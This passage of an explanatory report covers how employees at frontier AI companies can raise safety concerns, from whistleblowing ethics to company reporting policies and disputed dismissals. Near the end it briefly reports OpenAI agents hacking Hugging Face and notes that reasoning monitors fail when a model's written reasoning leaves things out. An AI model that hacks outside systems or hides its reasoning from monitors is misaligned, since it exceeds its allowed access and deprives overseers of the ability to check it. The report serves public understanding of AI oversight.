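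De George's conditions also leave out the benefits of the product. That mattered less for the Pinto, because Ford could have protected the fuel tank cheaply and still sold the car. Delaying an AI model also delays any good it would do, such as speeding up medical research. An engineer who counts the expected deaths from a release should also count the expected deaths from a delay, which may be just as hard to estimate.

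On Davis's theory, the engineer has to decide whether the company is doing something seriously wrong. Imposing a small risk on others is not always wrong, since everyone who drives does it. But the total risk from the release is much larger, and most of the people who bear it have not agreed to it and will get little of the profit. Reasonable people can disagree about whether that makes a lawful release a serious wrong, and the theory does not settle the question.

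Davis requires the belief in wrongdoing to be true as well as justified, and the engineer won't find out whether it is true by waiting. A smooth release would fit the board's estimate and the engineer's almost equally well. It is also unclear who counts as complicit. A tester who signs off on the release plainly contributes to it, while someone who improved the training code two years ago contributed without knowing about this model. Resigning would end the engineer's future contributions but would not remove past work from the model.

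However, the engineer in this example has no secret to reveal, because the company has published its results. The engineer can add only a judgement about them. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind did something similar in September 2026 when he wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". Contracts may restrict even this kind of speech, but it does not raise the same moral problem as a leak.

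Both theories are easier to apply if the company has instead skipped a promised test and told the public that it ran them all, because the engineer can prove this without knowing the chance of a pandemic. On Davis's theory, employees whose work supports the false claim must correct it if the deception is serious, even if the model has been on sale for a year without harming anyone. Before the release, De George's evidence condition is easy to meet, and publicity is more likely to work because managers would have to explain a broken promise. After a harmless year, his conditions would not require disclosure unless it would prevent some later harm.

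A third theory treats a broken promise like this as a failure of the organisation. In *Speaking Truth to Power*, Jing describes the philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola's view that an organisation works only if everyone performs their role properly. Reporting a failure is therefore part of the job, and it helps the organisation correct itself. This view suits frontier AI companies because a safety framework gives employees a standard to judge conduct by where the law has none. Jing objects that the view presupposes an organisation that is already open and accountable. AI companies are secretive for commercial and security reasons, and the people who wrote the framework can usually rewrite it.

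### What professional codes require

Engineers have written codes of ethics partly so that individuals don't have to work out their duties alone. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, adopted its current code in 2018. It obliges members to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm. If leaders do not act, members may need to blow the whistle, but they should first assess the situation carefully, because misguided reports can also do harm. The code calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning in particular. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should keep reassessing them while people use it, or not deploy it.

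The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) requires its members to put public safety first and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. In the 1990s, the ACM and the IEEE's computing society wrote a code for software engineers that covers both actual and "potential" dangers that an engineer reasonably believes exist. The Conversation's *Where were the whistleblowers in the Volkswagen emissions scandal?* points out that this code also recognises duties to employers, including confidentiality, but puts the public interest first when the two conflict.

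These codes set a lower threshold than De George's test, since a risk that "might" cause harm is enough. Under them, the engineer in the example clearly has a duty to report the risk to someone. But the codes don't set a minimum probability, and nearly any powerful model might cause some harm. They are most useful for reports inside the company, where a mistaken report does relatively little harm.

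The codes also bind AI staff weakly. A doctor who seriously breaks professional rules can lose the licence to practise. The ACM can expel a member, but nobody needs to belong to it, or hold any licence, to train a frontier model. The American body that sets engineering licence exams dropped its exam for software engineers in 2019 because so few people took it. The joint code already existed when Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while a test was running. The Conversation observes that engineers very rarely blow the whistle because the personal consequences are usually so severe.

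Besides penalising unsafe work, licences would make it harder for a company to replace an AI researcher who refuses to do it. An engineer who refuses to sign off an unsafe bridge knows that any replacement would risk a licence by signing. AI researchers have no licence to lose, so if one refuses, the company can look for someone less worried. But a licensing body would have to decide what counts as safe practice in training a frontier model, and experts do not yet agree on that.

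### The ethics of leaking

Some disclosures would cause the harm that the employee wants to prevent. If someone leaks a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run it without the company's safeguards, and nobody can get the weights back. Instructions for bypassing safeguards, details of the company's computer security, and test records that show how a model helped to design a pathogen are dangerous for similar reasons. An employee should not publish such material, even to prove that the company is reckless.

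Employees rarely need to reveal security-sensitive details to expose wrongdoing. For example, they can say that managers released a model after it failed the company's own biological weapons test without explaining how to exploit the model. But a company can also label embarrassing facts as security-sensitive, so employees should not accept the label without asking whether publication would help someone steal or misuse a model or would only embarrass management. Revealing that a test was skipped or that the board was misled would usually only embarrass management.

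Security conflicts with De George's evidence condition because the documents that would convince an impartial observer may be too dangerous to publish. An employee can avoid this conflict by giving the documents to a regulator or another official body that can store them safely and act on them. The ACM's code similarly allows members to disclose confidential information when it is evidence of a violation of the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself, but only to appropriate authorities.

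This works only if an authority can receive the report. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that concerns should first go through an adequate anonymous process where one exists. Until such a process exists, they wanted to remain free to go to the public. This order is reasonable, but an employee who goes public because no official body will listen still has to leave out the dangerous details.

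Would-be leakers should also consider how many colleagues know the same facts. If any member of a group can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits will tend to act, a problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 employees know about a risk that they should keep secret, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to leak it. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If none of the other 19 has leaked, that is some evidence against leaking.

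Colleagues' silence is weak evidence that a concern is unfounded, because they may be afraid of losing their jobs or waiting for someone else to speak up. In September 2026 Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, said that people had long kept quiet about AI risk for fear of seeming too alarmist. An employee can learn more without publishing anything, by asking a few trusted colleagues why they have stayed silent or by consulting a lawyer.

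### Staying or leaving

Employees who no longer trust their company also have to decide whether to go on working there. Those who have left in recent years gave different reasons:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it neared AI able to match people at most work.
- Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team there, left in May 2024 because he thought products had taken priority over safety.
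- Suchir Balaji helped to collect training data at OpenAI and came to believe that using it broke copyright law. He told the New York Times in October 2024: "If you believe what I believe, you have to just leave the company."
- Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left that same month to publish more freely and be more independent.

Balaji's reason for leaving is the closest to Davis's theory, since he objected to his own part in what he saw as a wrong and then spoke about it publicly. Brundage left because of what he could do outside the company. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, which makes sense if he objected to one company's priorities, but would make little sense if he thought that no company should build these systems.

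Other people with serious fears stay, or even join. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith went to Anthropic in late 2025 to help shape the character of its models, although he thought the technology had an intolerable chance of destroying humanity's future. In September 2026, while working as a safety researcher at OpenAI, Julie Steele called for AI companies to slow down. When Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a coalition of AI staff that month, she encouraged those who stayed in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

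Those who stay can argue with the company's leaders and do safety work that might not happen without them. After Coxon's resignation, some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times. Outsiders would have had a harder time reaching those executives. But employees can use the prospect of influence to justify staying through almost anything, because they can always hope to have more of it next year. The argument for staying is more convincing when they can name a decision they changed or a task they do better than a likely replacement would.

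Employees often say that if they left, someone else would do the same work. If so, staying does little harm but also gives them little leverage, so they can't consistently use this excuse and also claim influence because they are hard to replace. Some could still be easy to replace as programmers but unusually willing to object. For them, staying makes sense only if they do object.

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams questioned whether people should take a job they object to because someone worse would otherwise do it. He described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If George declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work with more zeal. A simple count of consequences favours taking the job. Williams thought this left out George's integrity, because people have a special responsibility for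 what they themselves do. An AI researcher who accepts this view may have to leave even if a less careful person takes over.

Safety researchers face this problem too, because work that makes models less dangerous can also make them easier to sell. For example, researchers worked on training models with human ratings partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and OpenAI then used this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Safety staff therefore can't assume that their work only reduces risk, though they have a better case for staying than people whose whole job is to make models more capable.

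Published career advice reflects the same disagreement. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good through their careers, has recommended some safety, security and policy jobs at frontier AI companies but warned that work advancing AI capabilities may do harm. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps to run the discussion site LessWrong, urged 80,000 Hours to remove all OpenAI jobs from its job board, including safety roles. He argued that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments and treated its staff badly, so a careers adviser should stop sending it talented people. 80,000 Hours continued to list some safety and security roles there. They disagreed mainly about whether a safety researcher at OpenAI could still achieve much, and the answer may differ between companies and change over time.

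Employees who stay also risk a gradual change in their own judgement, because their colleagues favour carrying on and their shares give them a financial reason to do the same. Jing draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault to argue that power relations shape conscience. If so, employees cannot treat their conscience as independent of the company. Jing goes much further and denies that there is any ultimate truth for a whistleblower to tell. Readers can accept the claim about conscience and reject the one about truth, since a test record is accurate or inaccurate whatever the company's culture.

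Doubts can also build up. Coxon said that his decision to leave "was mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped", which suggests that the timing of a resignation may depend as much on exhaustion as on anything the company has just done. Employees can guard against both kinds of drift by writing down, before they join or while they are calm, what would make them leave, and giving a copy to a friend outside the industry. Someone who has written "I will leave if we release a model that failed its own safety tests" may still stay when that happens, but will have to explain why to the friend.

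## How can an employee raise a safety concern inside the company?

An employee who stays and objects to a decision usually has to persuade someone with the power to change it. Under De George's test for going public, employees should try this first. Most frontier AI companies have a similar escalation path, from the employee's own manager up to the board, though employees can often skip steps.

Some people who receive safety concerns can change a launch plan, while others can only investigate whether someone broke a rule. Many safety concerns involve no broken rule, and those give investigators nothing to look into. For example, an engineer might think a release is too dangerous even though it is lawful and fully tested.

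### From the manager to the board

Employees usually raise a concern with their manager first, who can have a test repeated, assign more people to it or ask for a later launch date. Managers can rarely stop a launch themselves, and their own bosses can overrule them. OpenAI expects its managers to pass concerns on promptly, but a manager who has promised to meet a launch date has a reason to hesitate.

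An employee can also go to the team that tests models for dangerous abilities or reviews their safeguards. These colleagues are best placed to judge a technical claim, and they can put a warning in the documents that executives read before a launch. But they usually only advise, so the executives responsible for the launch can overrule them or reorganise the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

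Employees can tell the officer or committee that runs the company's safety framework that a model has reached a risk threshold or that its safeguards are too weak. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves launches together with the chief executive, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. The board can overrule any of these people.

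Legal and compliance staff investigate whether anyone broke a law or a company rule. They can read records, interview people and recommend discipline, but they need technical colleagues to tell them whether a model is dangerous. Executives decide what to do with the investigation's findings. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, urges employees to consult their own lawyer before raising a serious concern. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that company lawyers must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's.

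An anonymous hotline lets employees reach compliance staff without giving their names. The people who run it can pass a report on, but they have no extra power to act on it. Anonymity protects people less in a small team. If only four people knew that a test had failed, their manager can probably guess who reported it.

The board can delay a launch or, as OpenAI's did in 2023, dismiss the chief executive. Whoever appoints the directors can overrule them by replacing them. Directors also meet only occasionally and rely on briefings from the executives whose decision the employee is questioning. In 2024 OpenAI said it held regular question-and-answer sessions between staff and the board, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Such sessions suit general questions better than a complaint about a colleague.

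### OpenAI

OpenAI expanded its Raising Concerns Policy from three pages to 13 in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Under the policy, contractors should raise a concern with their own employer first if it is not an emergency and does not involve OpenAI's employees.

OpenAI distinguishes between misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, including intentionally breaching OpenAI's AI safety policies. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include weak safeguards, gaps in testing and failures to follow its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

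OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and to update the employee within 30 days. It checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns an investigator, and may tell the board's audit committee about serious allegations. It may also contact the employee 30 to 45 days after some investigations, including those into retaliation, to ask whether anyone has punished them.

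OpenAI sets no such deadlines for AI safety concerns. It prefers that staff discuss them during ordinary work, because judging them takes a lot of technical context. Employees can still go to the compliance team at any time, directly or through the anonymous Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024. Compliance staff then consult experts and check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can close the matter if so, or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI does not consider this process a formal investigation.

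There is a good reason to treat safety concerns differently, since experts often disagree about risks and compliance staff should not overturn a decision just because one researcher dislikes it. But the staff check only who made a decision and what those people knew, so they can approve a dangerous decision if well-informed executives made it. AIWI also found no way to appeal and could not tell how independent the compliance team is from executives.

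The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, it recommends what safeguards a model needs. It can recommend a release, more testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI did not name the group's members when it published the framework in April 2025, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many members are also responsible for launching products.

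The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. It gained the authority to delay launches in 2024, according to Peters in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. It had four members at the time, including its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Sam Altman was no longer a member. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

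Some disputed decisions may not reach either body. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before OpenAI's own staff can use it outside research and another before its public release, but OpenAI says only that it "may" review these decisions with the SAG. The process could also change, because OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

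OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports a concern in good faith. The person's belief must be reasonable, but it can turn out to be wrong. The promise also covers people who refuse to take part in misconduct. OpenAI counts isolating someone as retaliation, but not "honest feedback or performance management". An employee who gets a bad review after complaining may therefore have to show that the complaint caused it.

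### Anthropic

Anthropic's published channel is for reporting breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), these reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also runs the framework, approves decisions to develop or release models, and interprets the policy where it is unclear. An employee who thinks a release broke the policy may therefore be reporting it to the person who approved it.

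Anthropic has reduced this conflict of interest. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff could send anonymous reports to the RSO. They can now also choose to send them to at least one executive who does not work under the RSO. Any report about the RSO's conduct must go to at least one director. Anthropic has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, who approves launches jointly with the RSO and is probably the boss of any executive who receives reports.

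Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly and to protect employees who make them from retaliation, but it does not set a specific deadline for investigations. If investigators confirm a report that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic has to tell the board promptly. The board also gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that investigators reject. Managers therefore can't keep a formal report from the board simply by rejecting it, though the board may not hear about it for up to three months.

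Anthropic has used an outside platform for anonymous reports, which doesn't require a company login. An employee could use it from a personal phone or after leaving the company, and could log back in to the platform later to answer questions.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) narrowed what employees can report as a breach. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. An employee who thought Anthropic was going ahead without those safeguards could report a breach. Anthropic now describes many of its safety plans as public goals rather than firm commitments. If it missed one of these goals, it would have to disclose that but would not necessarily have broken the policy.

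Employees can still report a launch without the required approval, or a safeguard the company dropped without disclosing it. They can also cite Anthropic's remaining promise to delay if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research. But in most other cases, employees who think the company should stop have less to cite than before.

Anthropic employees can express disagreement by giving feedback on the company's Risk Reports, without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. The company publishes a report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Experts on the staff draft the report and ask colleagues for feedback. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive this feedback before they approve the report, and must then pass the feedback to the board.

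However, in July 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of employees who must receive the unredacted report. Previously, all staff with regular clearance had to receive it. Now only 200 people must, about 4% of the workforce that September, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its risks is too sensitive to share more widely as the company grows. But the change also means that fewer people can spot a mistake in the most sensitive parts.

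The feedback also goes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The trustees receive regular briefings and can demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Both the trustees and the board must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models create similar risks anyway. But the RSP does not list the trustees among the people who receive staff reports.

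In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) updated its policy on reporting breaches of the RSP. The update added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which is easier than accusing a colleague. When Anthropic first released the policy, AIWI asked how it relates to the company's rules on other kinds of wrongdoing, and how far it covers contractors and research partners. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also mentions a general whistleblowing policy. The company described its whistleblowing policy as non-public in a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

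### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind has published more about its review councils than about how staff can raise concerns. In April 2025 it described two councils. Its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its head of responsibility, Helen King, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from very capable future systems. A concern brought to either council would reach senior people who can influence a launch, although Google's executives can overrule them. DeepMind did not explain how an individual employee could do this, so most would probably have to go through a manager or the team preparing a review.

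DeepMind's staff can also use the reporting channels of its parent company, Google. Google's public code of conduct invites employees to report violations to managers, human resources staff or a compliance helpline, and forbids retaliation. This process works for reporting a broken rule but is less suitable for arguing about how dangerous a model is. AIWI's *AI Companies*, which compares what companies have published, lists DeepMind as having an unpublished whistleblowing policy.

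AIWI gives Anthropic, Meta and xAI the same rating. Anthropic presumably received it because its published policy covers only the RSP. Meta's public code of conduct forbids retaliation, but a researcher can't learn from it who would assess a concern about a model. xAI said in July 2025 that its policy was private because it applied only to its own employees, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025). This is a weak reason, since people deciding whether to work there also need to know how the company treats complaints. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, whose policies may now apply as well.

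AIWI does not rate Microsoft. In its 2025 safety framework for frontier models, Microsoft allows employees to report concerns about the framework through its existing channels, anonymously if they wish, and promises to protect them from retaliation. Senior executives or their delegates decide whether to deploy a model.

A company may have a working channel for raising safety concerns even if it publishes nothing about it. California, for example, requires large frontier developers to let certain staff report catastrophic risks anonymously.

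### How the published channels compare

The table covers only what the companies have made public.

| Company | Anonymous reports | Independence of the recipient | Deadline for a reply | Protection promised | Former staff and contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, with anonymous follow-up | Internal compliance team; independence unclear, according to AIWI | Misconduct: 2 business days to acknowledge, 30 days for an update. AI safety: none | No retaliation for good-faith reports or for refusing misconduct | Contractors covered; former staff named only in the EU appendix |
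| Anthropic (breaches of the RSP) | Yes | RSO, or an executive outside the RSO's reporting line; a director if the report is about the RSO | "Promptly", with no number of days | No retaliation | Outside platform has worked without a staff login; AIWI questioned the coverage of contractors |
| Google DeepMind | No AI-specific terms published | Google's compliance staff for breaches of its code | Not published | Google's code forbids retaliation | No AI-specific terms published |
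| Meta | No AI-specific terms published | Not published for AI concerns | Not published | Meta's code forbids retaliation | No AI-specific terms published |
| xAI | Not published | Not published | Not published | Policy exists but is private | Policy applied only to xAI employees in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Yes, including concerns about its safety framework | Existing company channels | None in the framework | No retaliation | Framework mentions only employees |

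OpenAI is the only company in the table that sets reply deadlines in days, but those deadlines don't apply to the concerns that matter most here. Anthropic gives staff a better chance of bypassing a recipient who has a conflict of interest, but only if they can describe the problem as a breach of the RSP.

### A test cut short before a launch

In this invented example, an evaluator at OpenAI reviews a dangerous-capability test that measures whether a new model will give usable help with a biological weapon. The evaluator finds that the team planned 400 attempts to get such help but stopped after 100, none of which succeeded. The launch summary reports "no successful attempts" without giving the number of attempts, and the launch is nine days away.

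The missing attempts could matter a lot. If the model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts, independently each time, the chance of seeing no dangerous help in 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 400 attempts, it is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. The evaluator knows that the summary makes the evidence look stronger than it is, even without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

The evaluator's concern can stall at each of these points:

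1. **The manager.** The evaluator asks the manager to finish the test. The manager may honestly think that 100 failures are enough, or may have been the one who stopped the test. The concern stalls if the manager promises to look into it but sets no date.

2. **The safety team.** The evaluator asks the safety team to add the number of attempts to the summary. This is the cheapest remedy, because one extra sentence would tell everyone further up what happened. The concern stalls if the team has already signed off and doesn't want to reopen the review.

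3. **The Safety Advisory Group.** The group could recommend running the other 300 attempts. The concern stalls if nobody sends the decision to the group, or if the group sees only the uncorrected summary. OpenAI's leaders can also reject its advice.

4. **The compliance team.** The evaluator reports the problem directly or through the Integrity Line. If someone deliberately broke OpenAI's testing policy, this is misconduct, and the evaluator should get an update within 30 days. If someone stopped the test in good faith, it is an AI safety concern with no deadline. The launch may come first in both cases, since OpenAI's policy does not promise to delay a launch during a review.

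5. **The experts whom the compliance team consults.** They may be the same people who stopped the test, and OpenAI's policy mentions a check for conflicts of interest only for misconduct. The concern stalls if they conclude that the right people have already made the decision. The evaluator can make this less likely by stressing that the decision-makers didn't know about the missing attempts, because the review is supposed to check whether they had enough information.

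6. **The board's safety committee.** The committee can delay the launch, but the policy gives the evaluator no direct route to it. The concern stalls if compliance staff and executives don't pass it on, or if the directors hear only the executives' side.

7. **After the launch.** OpenAI can still finish the test and withdraw the model if it fails. But a delay of a few days has now become the withdrawal of a product that customers use, so executives have more reason to accept the original result. Anyone who wanted dangerous help may also have got it already.

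Reporting anonymously may not help the evaluator much if only a few people saw the test records, and it makes the statistics harder to explain in person. The evaluator should keep dated notes in the company's systems and tell investigators where to find the records, because OpenAI treats taking documents outside its systems as misconduct unless the law protects it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, a reason the researchers called a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

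At Anthropic, the evaluator could report the same problem to an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's reporting line if the shortened test broke the Responsible Scaling Policy. The board would hear about the report in a quarterly update, even if investigators rejected it. But with the launch nine days away, that update could easily come too late.

De George would want the evaluator to take the concern to the board before going public, which is hard to do in nine days without a direct route to its members. However, OpenAI's policy lets staff contact a regulator or California's attorney general at any time, without telling the company first.

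## What has happened when employees raised concerns inside?

Most of what outsiders know about safety concerns inside frontier AI companies comes from people who left, often on bad terms, and from the companies' replies to them. The best-documented cases are from OpenAI. Managers there heard some concerns and went ahead anyway, and several employees lost their jobs after speaking up, though the reasons are disputed. But OpenAI has also dropped a planned release because of tests by its own staff.

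### Two warnings that reached OpenAI's board

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the required approval of the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the lapse by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. By then it was too late to prevent the test. Microsoft first denied to the New York Times in June 2024 that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the joint board had not reviewed it beforehand.

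Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had shared the memo with colleagues and managers and, after a serious security incident, with some board members. He said that sharing it angered the company's leaders and that he received a formal warning for it.

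OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 along with another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* relays a report that an internal investigation had accused both of leaking, though it was unclear what. Aschenbrenner said his supposed leak was a safety planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, which he considered normal practice. He also said the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

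Both sides could be partly right. Aschenbrenner admits sending the document, so OpenAI may have had a real breach to punish, but it may have punished him more harshly because he had gone to the board. To test this, outsiders would need to compare his treatment with that of other people who shared similar documents, and only OpenAI has those records.

OpenAI staff had little chance to correct problems privately in the months after the November 2023 board crisis. The company commissioned an investigation into Sam Altman's conduct, which concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

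### Concerns that managers heard and did not act on

Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, objected to how OpenAI divided its computing power. In July 2023 the company had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. When he resigned in May 2024, Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its work into other research groups. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

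Neither Leike nor OpenAI said how much computing power the team had received. OpenAI's promise of computing power was also hard to break because it covered four years, so the company could supply very little in the first ten months and still claim to be on schedule. The promise applied only to the computing power that OpenAI had in mid-2023, which became a smaller share of the total with every new data centre. An employee who wants to hold managers to a promise like this needs a figure for each quarter.

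David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, made a broader complaint when he left in 2026 after more than three years. He argued in The Atlantic that the company fixes safety problems only after they appear, and that it has far less redundancy and rigour than industries such as nuclear power. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his view that changing this from inside was nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. This is an opinion about a whole company, so outsiders have no single decision to check. But speed would explain why a concern can fail even when nobody rejects it, since a launch or a training run may be over before anyone has answered.

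Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote a 25-page proposal in early 2026 with contract language and oversight rules for any deal with the Pentagon. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that fairly junior staff gave it a first review and the senior staff never got back to him. Google signed a deal a few weeks later, and he learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 pm. According to *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, a DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly assured staff that Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands.

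Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that Google says it reviews such contracts under a consistent process and gives employees dedicated channels for raising concerns. Turner got his proposal to Hassabis, the head of his laboratory, which few employees manage. It stalled when Hassabis passed it to people who had no obligation to reply to Turner.

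### Andreas Kirsch's formal disclosure

In September 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, made what he describes as a protected disclosure. The law protects a person from punishment for such a report if its content, its recipient and the person's belief meet set conditions. Kirsch objected to a term in his contract that barred him from ever criticising Google, and he says nothing changed.

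Kirsch resigned in early October over Google's military work and published the term on 21 October. The same day, the BBC ran an interview with Sofia Liguori, who had also resigned and faced the same restriction. Dozens of British staff then discussed it on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the term against people who leave. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the post-employment restriction from new hires' contracts. Existing contracts did not change, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

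The order of events suggests that publicity achieved in nine days what a private report had not in several weeks. But changing a large company's contracts takes time, and Google did not say when it began, so lawyers may already have been working on Kirsch's complaint when he published. If so, Google could have avoided much of the trouble by telling him so.

### Dismissals with a disputed reason

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the planned launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her concerns and that she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, treat the case as part of a pattern but concede that almost nobody can prove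 the firing was retaliation. Koch founded AIWI and all three are arguing for a stronger law, so they are not neutral.

OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers that autumn is better documented, because both sides published statements. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on AI safety and on making models follow human intentions. Korbak had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check it for signs of misbehaviour, but this fails if the written reasoning leaves things out. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to preserve this kind of monitoring.

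Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests whether people could lose control of AI systems. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face in July. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, which he took to mean leaking. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

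Wang says that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she had been given access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it.

After OpenAI dismissed them, the three researchers wrote to its directors and several of its safety bodies. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators and to preserve the monitoring of its models, and warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it agreed with these recommendations. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ, OpenAI later told NPR that all three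 had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator.

Timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation. Safety researchers raise concerns as part of their job, so almost any safety researcher whom OpenAI fires will have raised one recently. Three dismissals in one week look more suspicious, but a single investigation into shared documents could also explain them. OpenAI has described the breach only in general terms. It has good reasons to keep personnel matters private, including the employees' privacy, but giving each of the three a specific written reason would have let them answer it and let a court or regulator check it.

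The dismissals can discourage colleagues even if OpenAI is telling the truth. Someone whose job includes talking to outside evaluators has to guess which conversation might get them fired. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing anyone's case by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with evaluators.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

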